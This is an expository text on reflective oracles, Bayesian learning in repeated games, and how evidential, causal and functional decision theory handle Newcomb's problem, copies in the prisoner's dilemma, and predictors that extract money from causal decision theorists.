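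Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, dropped all restrictions on beliefs and learning methods and assumed instead that the players are unsure of each other's payoffs. In their version of Matching Pennies, the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone if both coins show heads, a milk shake if both show tails, and a coke or a bag of chips if the coins differ. Each player knows only its own tastes, which are drawn once at random from a continuous range.

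Two good predictors can't both make definite choices in Matching Pennies, so at least one must randomise. A rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected value. If a player expects heads with a probability of 0.127, for example, that player's payoffs for the four outcomes must make the two moves equally valuable at exactly that probability. There are only finitely many possible histories after any number of rounds (4^10, or about a million, after ten), so a player could hold only finitely many predictions. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that they make the moves equally valuable at any of these predictions is zero. At least one player therefore predicts badly in almost every round.

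Foster and Young proved that this also holds for players who plan ahead, and that these players' strategies don't come close to a Nash equilibrium. An onlooker might not notice, because average play can still approach the equilibrium frequencies. This happens in games like Matching Pennies when each player responds to how often the other has made each move, although the players never learn to predict each other.

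### Questions that a program can ask about itself

Reflective oracles avoid the regress because no agent has to run another agent's program. In the design of Fallenstein and colleagues, an agent asks the oracle whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a number p. M may itself consult the oracle. The following rules apply if M always stops and outputs 0 or 1.

| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
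|---|---|
| Greater than p | Always yes |
| Less than p | Always no |
| Exactly p | Yes or no, at random, with any odds |

Suppose a program asks an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle says. A definite yes would make it output 0 and a definite no would make it output 1, so neither can be correct. If the oracle says yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The oracle may randomise its answer only when the program's probability is exactly one half, so x must be 1/2. If asked whether the same program outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.4, the oracle must always say yes.

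It isn't obvious that one oracle can satisfy these rules for all programs at once. To prove that it can, Fallenstein and colleagues start with a provisional number for every query, the probability of a yes, and one for every program, the probability that it outputs 1. They then define which revisions of these numbers are allowed:

1. A program's new number comes from running it for one step and looking up the number of the state it reaches. If the step is a coin toss or a query, the new number is the average over the possible results.
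2. A query's new number is 1 if the program's number is greater than p, and 0 if it is smaller. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.

An oracle that obeys the rules corresponds to a set of numbers that is an allowed revision of itself, called a fixed point. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the allowed revisions always form a non-empty set without gaps and don't jump as the starting numbers change. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version for infinitely many numbers. The theorem applies because the oracle can randomise. For the self-contradicting program, the new value of x is 1 when x is below one half and 0 when x is above it. A rule that jumped straight from 1 to 0 would have no fixed point, but randomising allows every value in between when x is exactly one half, which makes x = 1/2 a fixed point.

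Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5, and it has some freedom in between. In effect, it assigns the missing 0.2 to the two outputs, so every program's output probabilities add up to 1.

This proof shows that an oracle exists without giving a way to find one. Leike and colleagues replaced it with a search that assigns rough answers to the first few queries, runs the programs for a limited number of steps and checks for contradictions. The search then adds more queries, steps and precision, and backtracks when it cannot continue. Each answer changes only finitely often, so the search eventually settles on a reflective oracle, although nobody can tell when. This oracle is therefore limit computable, in the terms used for AIXI. They also proved that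 no program can use reflective oracles to find out which programs stop, because the random answers hide too much information.

### Matching Pennies with a shared oracle

Suppose that two agents play Matching Pennies once and share an oracle. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. Each agent makes a single query about an auxiliary program E, which compares its two options:

```
E outputs 1 with probability  (value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2

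The agent asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2.
It shows heads if the answer is yes, and tails if it is no.
```

Let s be the probability that the first agent shows heads, and t the probability that the second does. The first agent wants the coins to match, so heads is worth t to it and tails is worth 1 − t, and so its program E outputs 1 with probability t. The second agent wants the coins to differ, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − s.

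If t is above one half, the oracle's answer makes the first agent show heads for certain. This forces the oracle's answer to the second agent's query, which makes the second agent show tails, so t is 0, a contradiction. If t is below one half, the first agent shows tails and the second shows heads, so t is 1, again a contradiction. So t must be 1/2. If s differed from one half, the second agent would make a definite choice and t would be 0 or 1, so s must also be 1/2.

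Both agents therefore play the equilibrium without tossing coins of their own, since the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Neither loops forever, because each makes one query and stops. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that makes them play it.

### Reflective AIXI

In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor combined a reflective oracle with AIXI. Leike and colleagues' version keeps AIXI's preference for simple programs but takes as its hypotheses all programs that may query the oracle. An agent that uses these hypotheses is itself one of them.

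To make predictions, AIXI has to average over programs that may never produce their next output. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so another program with access to it can compute the average that the agent uses.

The oracle also helps the agent choose between actions. Rewards are bounded and discounted, so a program can approximate the value of each action to any desired precision. Approximation can't settle an exact tie, which was one of the obstacles to computing ordinary AIXI. A single query to the oracle compares the two actions, and the oracle may answer at random if they tie. The best plan is therefore also the output of a program on the list, so a reflective AIXI that meets another can give the true hypothesis a positive probability.

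If agents of this kind know the game and each other's strategies, they can all play best responses, even after moves they never expected. But if they also have to learn the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules, or even that there is another player.

One agent tries to match the other's coin and repeats heads, heads, tails. The other tries to avoid a match and always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the time but would win every round if it always showed heads. The second wins one third of the time but would win every round if it repeated tails, tails, heads. Neither changes its routine, because each has a prior that gives high probability to worlds where any departure brings a reward of 0 forever. Each keeps getting some reward from its routine, so it never collects the evidence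 that would correct this belief. Both agents maximise expected reward and have the truth among their hypotheses, but they never approach a Nash equilibrium.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, rather than averaging over all its hypotheses. It acts for a long stretch as if that hypothesis were true, then draws again. Sooner or later it acts on the hypothesis that a departure is harmless. Leike and colleagues proved that if every player uses Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response approaches 1 in any computable game. The drawback is that the agents spend long stretches acting on hypotheses that are probably false, which a strict maximiser of expected reward would not do.

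### The repair of 2025

The 2016 result covered Thompson sampling in unknown games, but Kalai and Lehrer had asked about ordinary Bayesian players who know the game and never explore for the sake of exploring. Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor solved that case in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They acknowledge that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to the original problem.

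The list contains every strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out. One strategy on the list acts as a weighted mixture of all the others. A player who uses this mixture to predict an opponent gives some probability, or a "grain of truth", to every strategy on the list, and the player's best response to that prediction is also on the list. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so in any computable repeated game such players approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, very impatient players end up showing heads about half the time, although a Bayesian player never needs to randomise.

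Wyeth and colleagues also explain that their result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because their list violates Nachbar's requirement that every randomising strategy have a deterministic counterpart. If all the programs are numbered, a strategy can ask the oracle in round n what program n would do, and then do the opposite. Any deterministic strategy on the list is one of these programs, so it disagrees with this strategy in at least one round.

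Foster and Young's theorem needs payoffs drawn from a continuous range, so it doesn't apply to Wyeth and colleagues' setting, which allows only computable payoffs. Almost all numbers in a continuous range have endless decimals that no program can produce. The oracle is also free to choose its answers about programs that never stop, and this can make the values of two actions exactly equal, which Foster and Young's players could never achieve. The two theorems are therefore compatible, but the new one doesn't cover players whose private payoffs can take any value in a continuous range.

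The strategies are limit computable because a suitable oracle is, whereas AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit computable. The strategies are still far from being usable programs.

### A represented copy still gets 1 point

Agents with an oracle still defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma because they hold the copy's choice fixed while comparing their own options. No choice of oracle can change this. Dividing the payoffs by 4 puts them between 0 and 1. If the copy cooperates with probability s, cooperating is worth 3s/4 and defecting is worth (3s + 1)/4. The difference is −1/4 for every s, so the auxiliary program in their query, with 1 now standing for "cooperate", outputs 1 with probability (−1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/8.

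This is below one half whatever the copy does, so the oracle must answer no, and both agents defect. Two copies running the same program make the same query and receive the same answer, but they don't account for this in their calculations. In the repeated game, the convergence theorems don't determine whether the learners reach a cooperative equilibrium or permanent defection.

### Whose oracle?

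All these results assume that the agents share one oracle, but there are many reflective oracles. One critic objected that this assumption settles in advance which equilibrium the players will choose, which a theory of interacting agents ought to explain. Suppose two agents walk towards each other in a corridor, and each gets a point if both keep to the same side. Both keeping left, both keeping right, and each tossing a coin are all equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem implies that there is an oracle for each. If two agents with the same program consult different oracles, one may be certain that everybody keeps left while the other is certain that everybody keeps right.

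Real agents would have to use computable substitutes, and the critic saw no reason to expect only one kind of these either. A realistic account would probably include some form of negotiation. The critic also doubted that the oracle helps with anything except other agents, although the ability to reason about things more complex than oneself should be useful in general. The critic instead proposed hypotheses that make only partial predictions. For example, one might predict that the second of two digits differs from the first without giving any probability for the first. An agent could then learn some regularities in an equally powerful opponent without modelling all of it. The critic gave no proof that such agents reach an equilibrium.

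Wyeth and colleagues concede that the shared oracle is hard to justify for players in general. They suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They see less difficulty when one agent uses the same oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

The objection applies less strongly to copies than to strangers, because two instances of one program would come with the same substitute for the oracle, just as they come with the same prior. Copies could still disagree, though, if they stop searching for the oracle at different points. An instance on a faster computer might already have backtracked from an answer that its slower copy still relies on, and the two would then walk into each other in the corridor.

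## Treating a copy's choice as independent of one's own

Two agents that share a reflective oracle can model each other perfectly and still defect, because each compares its own moves while holding the other's move fixed. Causal decision theory makes this way of comparing options the general rule for rational choice. Philosophers have argued about the rule since 1969, mostly through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing boxes that doesn't involve a copy of the agent.

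### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A player may take either two boxes or only the second. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and she put the $1,000,000 in box B only if she expected the player to leave box A. The player's choice cannot change what is in the boxes. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

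One-boxers point out that people who take only box B nearly always find $1 million in it. Two-boxers answer that box B is already full or empty, and that taking box A as well adds $1,000 either way. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on which answer is right. According to the encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of the professional philosophers in a 2020 survey would take both boxes and 31.2% would take one.

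The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. With the payoffs used so far, the other player's cooperation is worth 3 points to a player, and defecting adds 1 point whatever the other does. The 1 point corresponds to the thousand in box A, and the 3 points to the million in box B. In both games the player can't affect whether the large prize is there. The only difference is that in Newcomb's problem the large prize depends on a prediction, and in the prisoner's dilemma it depends on what another player does. Lewis argued in 1979 that this difference is superficial:

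1. The prediction need not come before the choice. It could come at the same time or later, as long as the player can't affect it.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that the prize depends on some process whose result could serve as the basis for one.
3. The best process of this kind is a simulation, which puts a replica of the player in a replica of the situation and lets it choose.
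4. The other prisoner is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one.

Lewis concluded that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. An exact copy of the player acts as a perfect predictor. If the other prisoner is too unlike the player for one's choice to help predict the other's, the puzzle disappears, because every theory recommends defecting.

### Three rules for choosing

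Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, causal decision theory (CDT) the act with the best effects, and functional decision theory (FDT) the best output for the agent's algorithm. Leaving out the agent's observations, Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas for the three are:

```
EDT:  choose the a that maximises   E( V | act = a )
CDT:  choose the a that maximises   E( V | do(act = a) )
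FDT:  choose the a that maximises   E( V | do(output of this algorithm = a) )
```

V is the value of the outcome, and E( V | … ) is its expected value given whatever follows the bar. In the first formula, the agent treats its act as information and revises all its beliefs. The "do" in the second comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act to a, recalculates only what the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged. FDT applies the same operation to the algorithm's output, so everything that depends on that output changes too, including the moves of any copies.

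In Newcomb's problem, the expected value of taking one box under EDT is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. FDT gives the same two values, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same algorithm as the choice. Under CDT, the probability that box B is full is a fixed p whichever choice the agent makes, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

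Against an exact copy, the three rules give these values, where q is the probability that a CDT agent assigns to its copy's cooperating:

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | 3q | 3q + 1 | Defect |
| **FDT** | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

Suppose an imperfect copy's move matches the player's with probability m, whichever move the player makes. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3m on average. Defecting is worth 1 if the moves match and 4 if they don't, for an average of m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 3m. Cooperating is better when 3m > 4 − 3m, that is, when m is above 2/3, the break-even point given earlier.

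The phrase "whichever move the player makes" is essential. Two strangers who each cooperate 90% of the time for unrelated reasons make the same move in 82% of their games, well above two thirds. An EDT player would still defect, because the stranger is 90% likely to cooperate whether the player cooperates or defects. For EDT to recommend cooperating, the other's chance of cooperating must be more than 33⅓ percentage points higher when the player cooperates than when the player defects, because each percentage point of difference is worth 0.03 points and cooperating gives up 1 point. Lewis's equivalent general condition requires the average of the two chances of a match, one for each move, to exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one, here 1/3.

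The same one-third threshold applies to a player who isn't sure whether the other is a copy. If the other is an exact copy with probability s and otherwise an unrelated stranger, cooperating gains 3s and loses 1 under both EDT and FDT. A player who thinks there is a 40% chance of facing a copy should therefore cooperate under either theory.

### The premise that a copy puts in doubt

The case for defecting seems to need nothing but the payoff table. Written out in full, it has five premises:

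1. The other player either cooperates or defects.
2. If the other cooperates, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3.
3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0.
4. What the other does is independent of what the player does.
5. If one act earns more in every case, and which case holds is independent of the act, the player should choose that act.

The first three premises are beyond dispute. The fourth is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. For example, a cyclist could reason that a thief will either take the bicycle or leave it, and that not locking it saves trouble either way, so it is best not to lock it. This reasoning is wrong because the lock affects whether the thief takes the bicycle.

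Unlike the thief, a copy in another room is not affected by anything the player does. The fourth premise is therefore true in the causal sense, but it is false in the sense used in probability theory, because an observer who learns one copy's move also learns the other's. Scientific American (1974) discussed letters about Newcomb's problem in which many readers made this objection to the two-boxers' argument.

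The theories disagree about what justifies the fifth premise. Causal decision theorists hold that causal independence is enough. Evidential decision theorists require probabilistic independence, which copies don't have. Yudkowsky and Soares require that the other agent's move not depend on the same algorithm as one's own. In their view, holding a copy's move fixed while varying one's own is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They conclude that each theory has its own notion of dominance, so an appeal to dominance can't decide between them. This seems right, so the payoff table alone doesn't settle what a copy should do.

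### Superrationality

*Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints a June 1983 magazine column that argues for cooperation without any formal theory. Hofstadter had written to twenty friends and asked each for a single move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to use against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector matched with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

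Hofstadter hoped all the players would see that they were in the same position. If reasoning determines an answer, it determines the same answer for everyone, just as two schoolchildren in different states both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Then either everyone chooses C or everyone chooses D, and since $57 is more than $19, the answer must be C. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and count on the others to do the same.

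Fourteen of the twenty defected and got $43 each. The six cooperators got $15 each, and some of them had cooperated for personal reasons, including one who didn't want to go on record as a defector in an international journal.

Scott Buresh's answer is a clear case of assumed independence. Buresh assumed the others were thinking along the same lines, felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, and correctly estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. Buresh then treated this number as fixed, calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. Hofstadter points out that such a calculation favours defecting whatever the estimate is.

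A causal decision theorist can accept most of Hofstadter's argument. They can agree that if reason dictates one answer, all rational players will give it, but they think that answer is D (defect). Even if everyone will choose alike, it doesn't follow that anyone should choose what would be best if everyone chose it. That inference needs something like EDT or FDT, and Hofstadter's arithmetic analogy is an early statement of the idea behind FDT.

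The argument also depends on how much the players trust each other's reasoning. The postscript to the column shows this with a game in which each of twenty people can press a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If a player thinks each of the other nineteen has a 12% chance of pressing, holding back is worth only about $88 on average. A player who notices such a doubt also has reason to think that the others share it, which makes them more likely to press. Exact copies don't have this problem if they know they are copies.

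### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers usually leave with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000, and cooperating twins earn three times as much as defecting ones. One-boxers take this as evidence that they are right. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about getting the million. Box B was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". A defecting twin can likewise argue that its copy was going to defect anyway, so cooperating would have earned it 0 instead of 1.

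Lewis nevertheless conceded a standoff. He had looked for a point that both sides must accept, namely that a good enough predictor can reward irrational choices, whatever rationality turns out to be. But suppose a predictor announces that she will put a million in the box for anyone who makes the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If people believe her, making that choice becomes excellent news, so EDT counts it as rational, and the announcement contradicts itself. Followers of EDT can't foresee that following it will leave them poor, and they can consistently keep treating wealth as the test of rationality.

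*Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument from wealth doesn't settle the matter. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer propose judging a choice by how much wealth it creates in the long run instead of how much the chooser ends up with. Two-boxing adds $1,000 to whatever was already there, while one-boxing adds nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that calling one-boxing irrational assumes what is in dispute. They agree that a game would be unfair if it paid people for following a particular theory, but argue that Newcomb's predictor cares only about which boxes people take, not how they decide. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, answers with a game called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has put the million in box B only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes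 both boxes in this game, so committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

This game is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard because the payoff depends on what the player would do in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see why it should be less fair than the original. One of Schwarz's readers made a perhaps more useful point, that people constantly decide whether to trust others by predicting their behavior, whereas vengeful demons are rare. The comparison is even easier for software, because the twin prisoner's dilemma requires only two instances of one program and an ordinary conflict of interest, with no predictor or demon.

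### When an act is only a symptom

The main objection to EDT is that an act can be a sign of something bad without causing it. In the standard example, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking therefore has no reason to abstain, but EDT counts smoking as evidence that they will get the cancer. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, and if survival is worth $1,000,000 and smoking $1,000, the numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Under EDT, abstaining is then worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosopher James Joyce and others concluded that taking one box is as irrational as abstaining.

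Yudkowsky and Soares reject the analogy with a thought experiment about commitments. A CDT agent would bind itself to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill box B. It would refuse to bind itself to abstaining, because that wouldn't remove the lesion. Copies are like the predictor in this respect. An agent about to be duplicated would want to bind itself to cooperating, because the duplicate would inherit the commitment.

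Defenders of EDT have a good reply to the smoking example. The lesion affects the choice by producing a desire to smoke, so an agent that notices the desire learns nothing more about the lesion from its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be a sign of anything. They recommend replacing the example with one that this reply doesn't answer.

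A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't. EDT recommends paying, because only homeowners without termites pay after getting the letter. But paying doesn't remove any termites. If one house in a hundred has them, people who would refuse lose $10,000 on average, while people who would pay lose the same $10,000 to termites and another $990 to the predictor.

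An EDT agent refuses to pay only if it is already certain that it won't, because it then can't work out what paying would be evidence of. Joyce objects that a theory can't be correct if it works only for agents who already believe they will do the right thing, and Yudkowsky and Soares repeat this objection.

Self-fulfilling beliefs can also stop EDT agents from cooperating with their copies. Suppose an agent assigns a one-in-a-million chance to its algorithm choosing to cooperate, and a one-in-a-thousand chance to a hardware fault that reverses its move but not its copy's. If it did cooperate, a fault would be about a thousand times more likely than its algorithm's choice to be the reason, and the copy would almost certainly have defected. Cooperating is then worth almost nothing and defecting about 1 point, so the agent defects, as it expected. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar problem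 for a single agent that takes $1 instead of $100 because it believes that only a cosmic ray could make it take the $100. FDT avoids both failures because the agent considers what would follow if its algorithm chose differently, rather than what a surprising act would reveal.

### Supposing that an algorithm does what it doesn't do

To compare its options, an FDT agent has to consider what would be true if its algorithm gave an output that it doesn't give. But an algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If a program outputs "defect" on some input, it is contradictory to suppose that it outputs "cooperate" on that input, just as it is contradictory to suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 3159.

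Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. Their formula requires a diagram of everything that depends on the algorithm's output, and they say that working out this diagram from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be true, in which case denying it is contradictory.

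Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that mathematics helps here. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept everything that follows from the false assumption, however absurd. By that standard, if an algorithm that in fact defects were to cooperate, its copy would both cooperate and defect. Schwarz adds that an agent certain of basic arithmetic can't suppose a mathematical falsehood without breaking the laws of probability. But Joyce's theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to show that FDT is a proper form of expected-utility theory, assumes that those laws hold.

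Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that cooperates in this situation, which might be false but isn't contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea, in which the agent imagines running a different decision function. They argue that this doesn't help, because the copy still runs the actual function, and the agent has to imagine the copy behaving as if that function had a different output. This disagreement matters little for exact copies, where the diagram has one point for the algorithm and an arrow from it to each copy's move. Near-copies are harder, because someone would first have to decide when two programs count as running the same algorithm.

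Schwarz also objects to what FDT recommends to someone deciding whether to have children. This person knows that having children would make their life miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, they would probably never have existed. Because they would rather exist and be miserable than not exist, FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and lives much better. Supporters of FDT can reply that fewer people are born into families that choose not to have children, so fewer enjoy this advantage, but the reply will convince only those who already accept that one's own birth can count in favour of a decision.

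Schwarz would get copies to cooperate by changing what they want instead of how they decide. Suppose each copy values the other's points as much as its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating yields a total of 6 and defecting a total of 4. If the other defects, the totals are 4 and 2. Cooperating is now the dominant act, so even a CDT agent chooses it. Valuing the other's points more than a third as much as one's own would be enough, because cooperating loses an agent 1 point and gives the other 3.

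This solution avoids every puzzle about impossible suppositions, but it also changes how the agent treats strangers. An agent that cares about whoever it plays with will cooperate with a stranger who defects and score 0 points itself, whereas an FDT agent defects against strangers and cooperates only with copies. An agent that cares only about its copies would avoid this loss, but it would first have to recognise them.

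### Two doors

In the prisoner's dilemma, copies do well by making the same move. Suppose instead that two copies each choose a left or right door, without communicating, and each gets 1 point only if they choose different doors. Two deterministic copies with identical inputs always choose the same door, so they get nothing. If each copy privately flips a fair coin, they choose different doors half the time. A fair coin gives the best odds because, if each copy goes left with probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2.

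Hofstadter's column contains a larger version of this game. Twenty people may each send a telegram, and if exactly one does, that person wins a billion dollars. Identical reasoners should each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up, which produces exactly one telegram about 38% of the time. With two people, each should flip a coin instead, and the chance of success is one half.

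Suppose a CDT agent believes that its copy will go left with probability q. It holds this belief fixed, so it expects going right to succeed with probability q and going left to succeed with probability 1 − q. One of these is always at least one half, and the coin offers exactly one half. The agent would therefore pay nothing for a coin, even though it never wins without one because its copy makes the same choice.

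Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same mistake in a problem where Death has perfectly predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will look for him there. The man could escape only by acting unpredictably. A CDT agent in his place would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin, even though it would give him an even chance of surviving and he values his life at $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that someone could exploit such mistakes to drain a CDT agent of money. They note that the philosopher Arif Ahmed raised similar concerns about CDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

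Joyce proposes that in unstable problems like this, the agent should keep revising its beliefs until they agree with what it is inclined to do. In the two-door game, the agent ends up giving each door an even chance and being indifferent between them. If it then picks a door with a random source of its own, it will succeed half the time. A pseudorandom generator won't work, because the copies start it from the same number and get the same door. Even with a good source, the agent doesn't see that the randomness is what helps it.

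An EDT or FDT agent that knows about its copy assigns each definite choice a value of 0 and the coin a value of 1/2, so it would give up as much as half a point to use the coin. But it can't guarantee itself the full point. The game has two Nash equilibria in which the players always succeed, one for each way of dividing up the doors, and identical copies have no way to decide which of them goes left. Two strangers could do better by luck, if one always goes left and the other always goes right. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an FDT agent always loses when it must act differently from its own copy, while other kinds of agents facing that same copy might win. They consider the comparison unfair but have no general method for constructing a fair one.

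Copies can win every time if their inputs differ, for example if one sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2. But they may still fail if they apply the FDT formula above separately to each number. The first copy considers what would happen if the algorithm chose left on seeing a 1, while holding fixed the algorithm's choice on seeing a 2. If it has no information about that choice, the two doors look equally good. The second copy is in the same position, and both may break the tie by going left.

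Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule that gives an act for every possible input. There are four deterministic policies here:

| On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Points for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 |
| Left | Right | 1 |
| Right | Left | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |

Two policies tie for best, but the tie does no harm. Both copies go through the list in the same order, so they pick the same policy, which sends them to different doors.

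If the game is repeated, the copies can use private coins to become different. Each flips its own coin to choose a door until they first win, and on average they lose one round before then. After that win, one copy remembers going left and the other remembers going right, so each keeps to its own door and they win every later round.

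## How such agents lose to predictors and to other learners

When two copies defect against each other, both do badly and nobody profits. In exploitation, another party profits because the agent ignores that someone is modelling its choice, so that party has a reason to seek the agent out. Newcomb's problem gives the predictor no such reason, because it gains nothing when a CDT agent leaves with only $1,000. The agent also wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play, because it expects box B to be empty.

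### Two boxes for a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, constructed a case in which someone does profit. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take, so both boxes contain $3 if she expected no purchase. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

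A purchased box contains money only if the prediction was wrong, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, which is 25 cents less than the $1 the buyer pays. Declining costs nothing, and EDT recommends it.

A CDT agent reasons that it can't affect yesterday's prediction. It therefore values each box by the probability it gave to finding money there before taking its own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 or box 2, and p₀ its probability that she predicted no purchase:

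```
P(money in box 1)  =  p₀ + p₂
P(money in box 2)  =  p₀ + p₁
Sum                =  2p₀ + p₁ + p₂  =  1 + p₀
```

The sum is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more of containing the $3. Buying that box seems worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the agent buys it. Both calculations are correct, but the gain of 50 cents uses the agent's probabilities from before the choice, while the loss of 25 cents uses the probabilities given the choice. Once it has paid, the agent agrees with the seller that its box is probably empty.

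The buyer again assumes independence, this time from a predictor instead of a copy. A seller who has the buyer's program can run it in advance and see which box it takes. If the program is deterministic and both runs get the same inputs, her prediction is always right, and the buyer loses the full dollar every time.

### Paying not to play

Since the two sides disagree about how to calculate expected values, an expected loss may not persuade a causal decision theorist. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extended the case to a Dutch book, a series of offers that leads to a guaranteed loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents.

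On Monday, the agent treats its choice on Tuesday like any other future event. It expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so paying 20 cents looks like a saving. An agent that declined both offers would lose nothing. The CDT agent can see this on Monday, but it can't bind itself to decline on Tuesday.

Defenders of CDT can point out that a theory may reasonably give different advice at different times. For example, CDT favours committing to one box before Newcomb's predictor makes her forecast, but recommends taking both boxes afterwards. EDT's advice also changes if the player sees what is in the boxes. In both cases, though, an intervening event ends the player's influence or provides new evidence. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday, and that the agent merely stops treating the choice as a future event and starts treating it as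 its own.

### Which replies survive

The seller can profit from a CDT agent even if she predicts its choice only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The agent then expects to gain at least 5 cents, and she earns $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about 5 cents, on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost. Software is even easier to predict, so the objection that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough fails for the agents that matter here. A defender can also say that CDT isn't meant for such cases, but that leaves designers without guidance when other people can predict their agents.

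Randomising sometimes helps. If the seller has filled one box and the buyer chooses by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, the buyer gains 50 cents on average. But CDT never requires the coin, for the same reason as in the two-door game. An agent that settles ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and it keeps losing. The seller can also announce that she will empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Randomising then costs about $1, so the agent chooses without the coin and loses as before.

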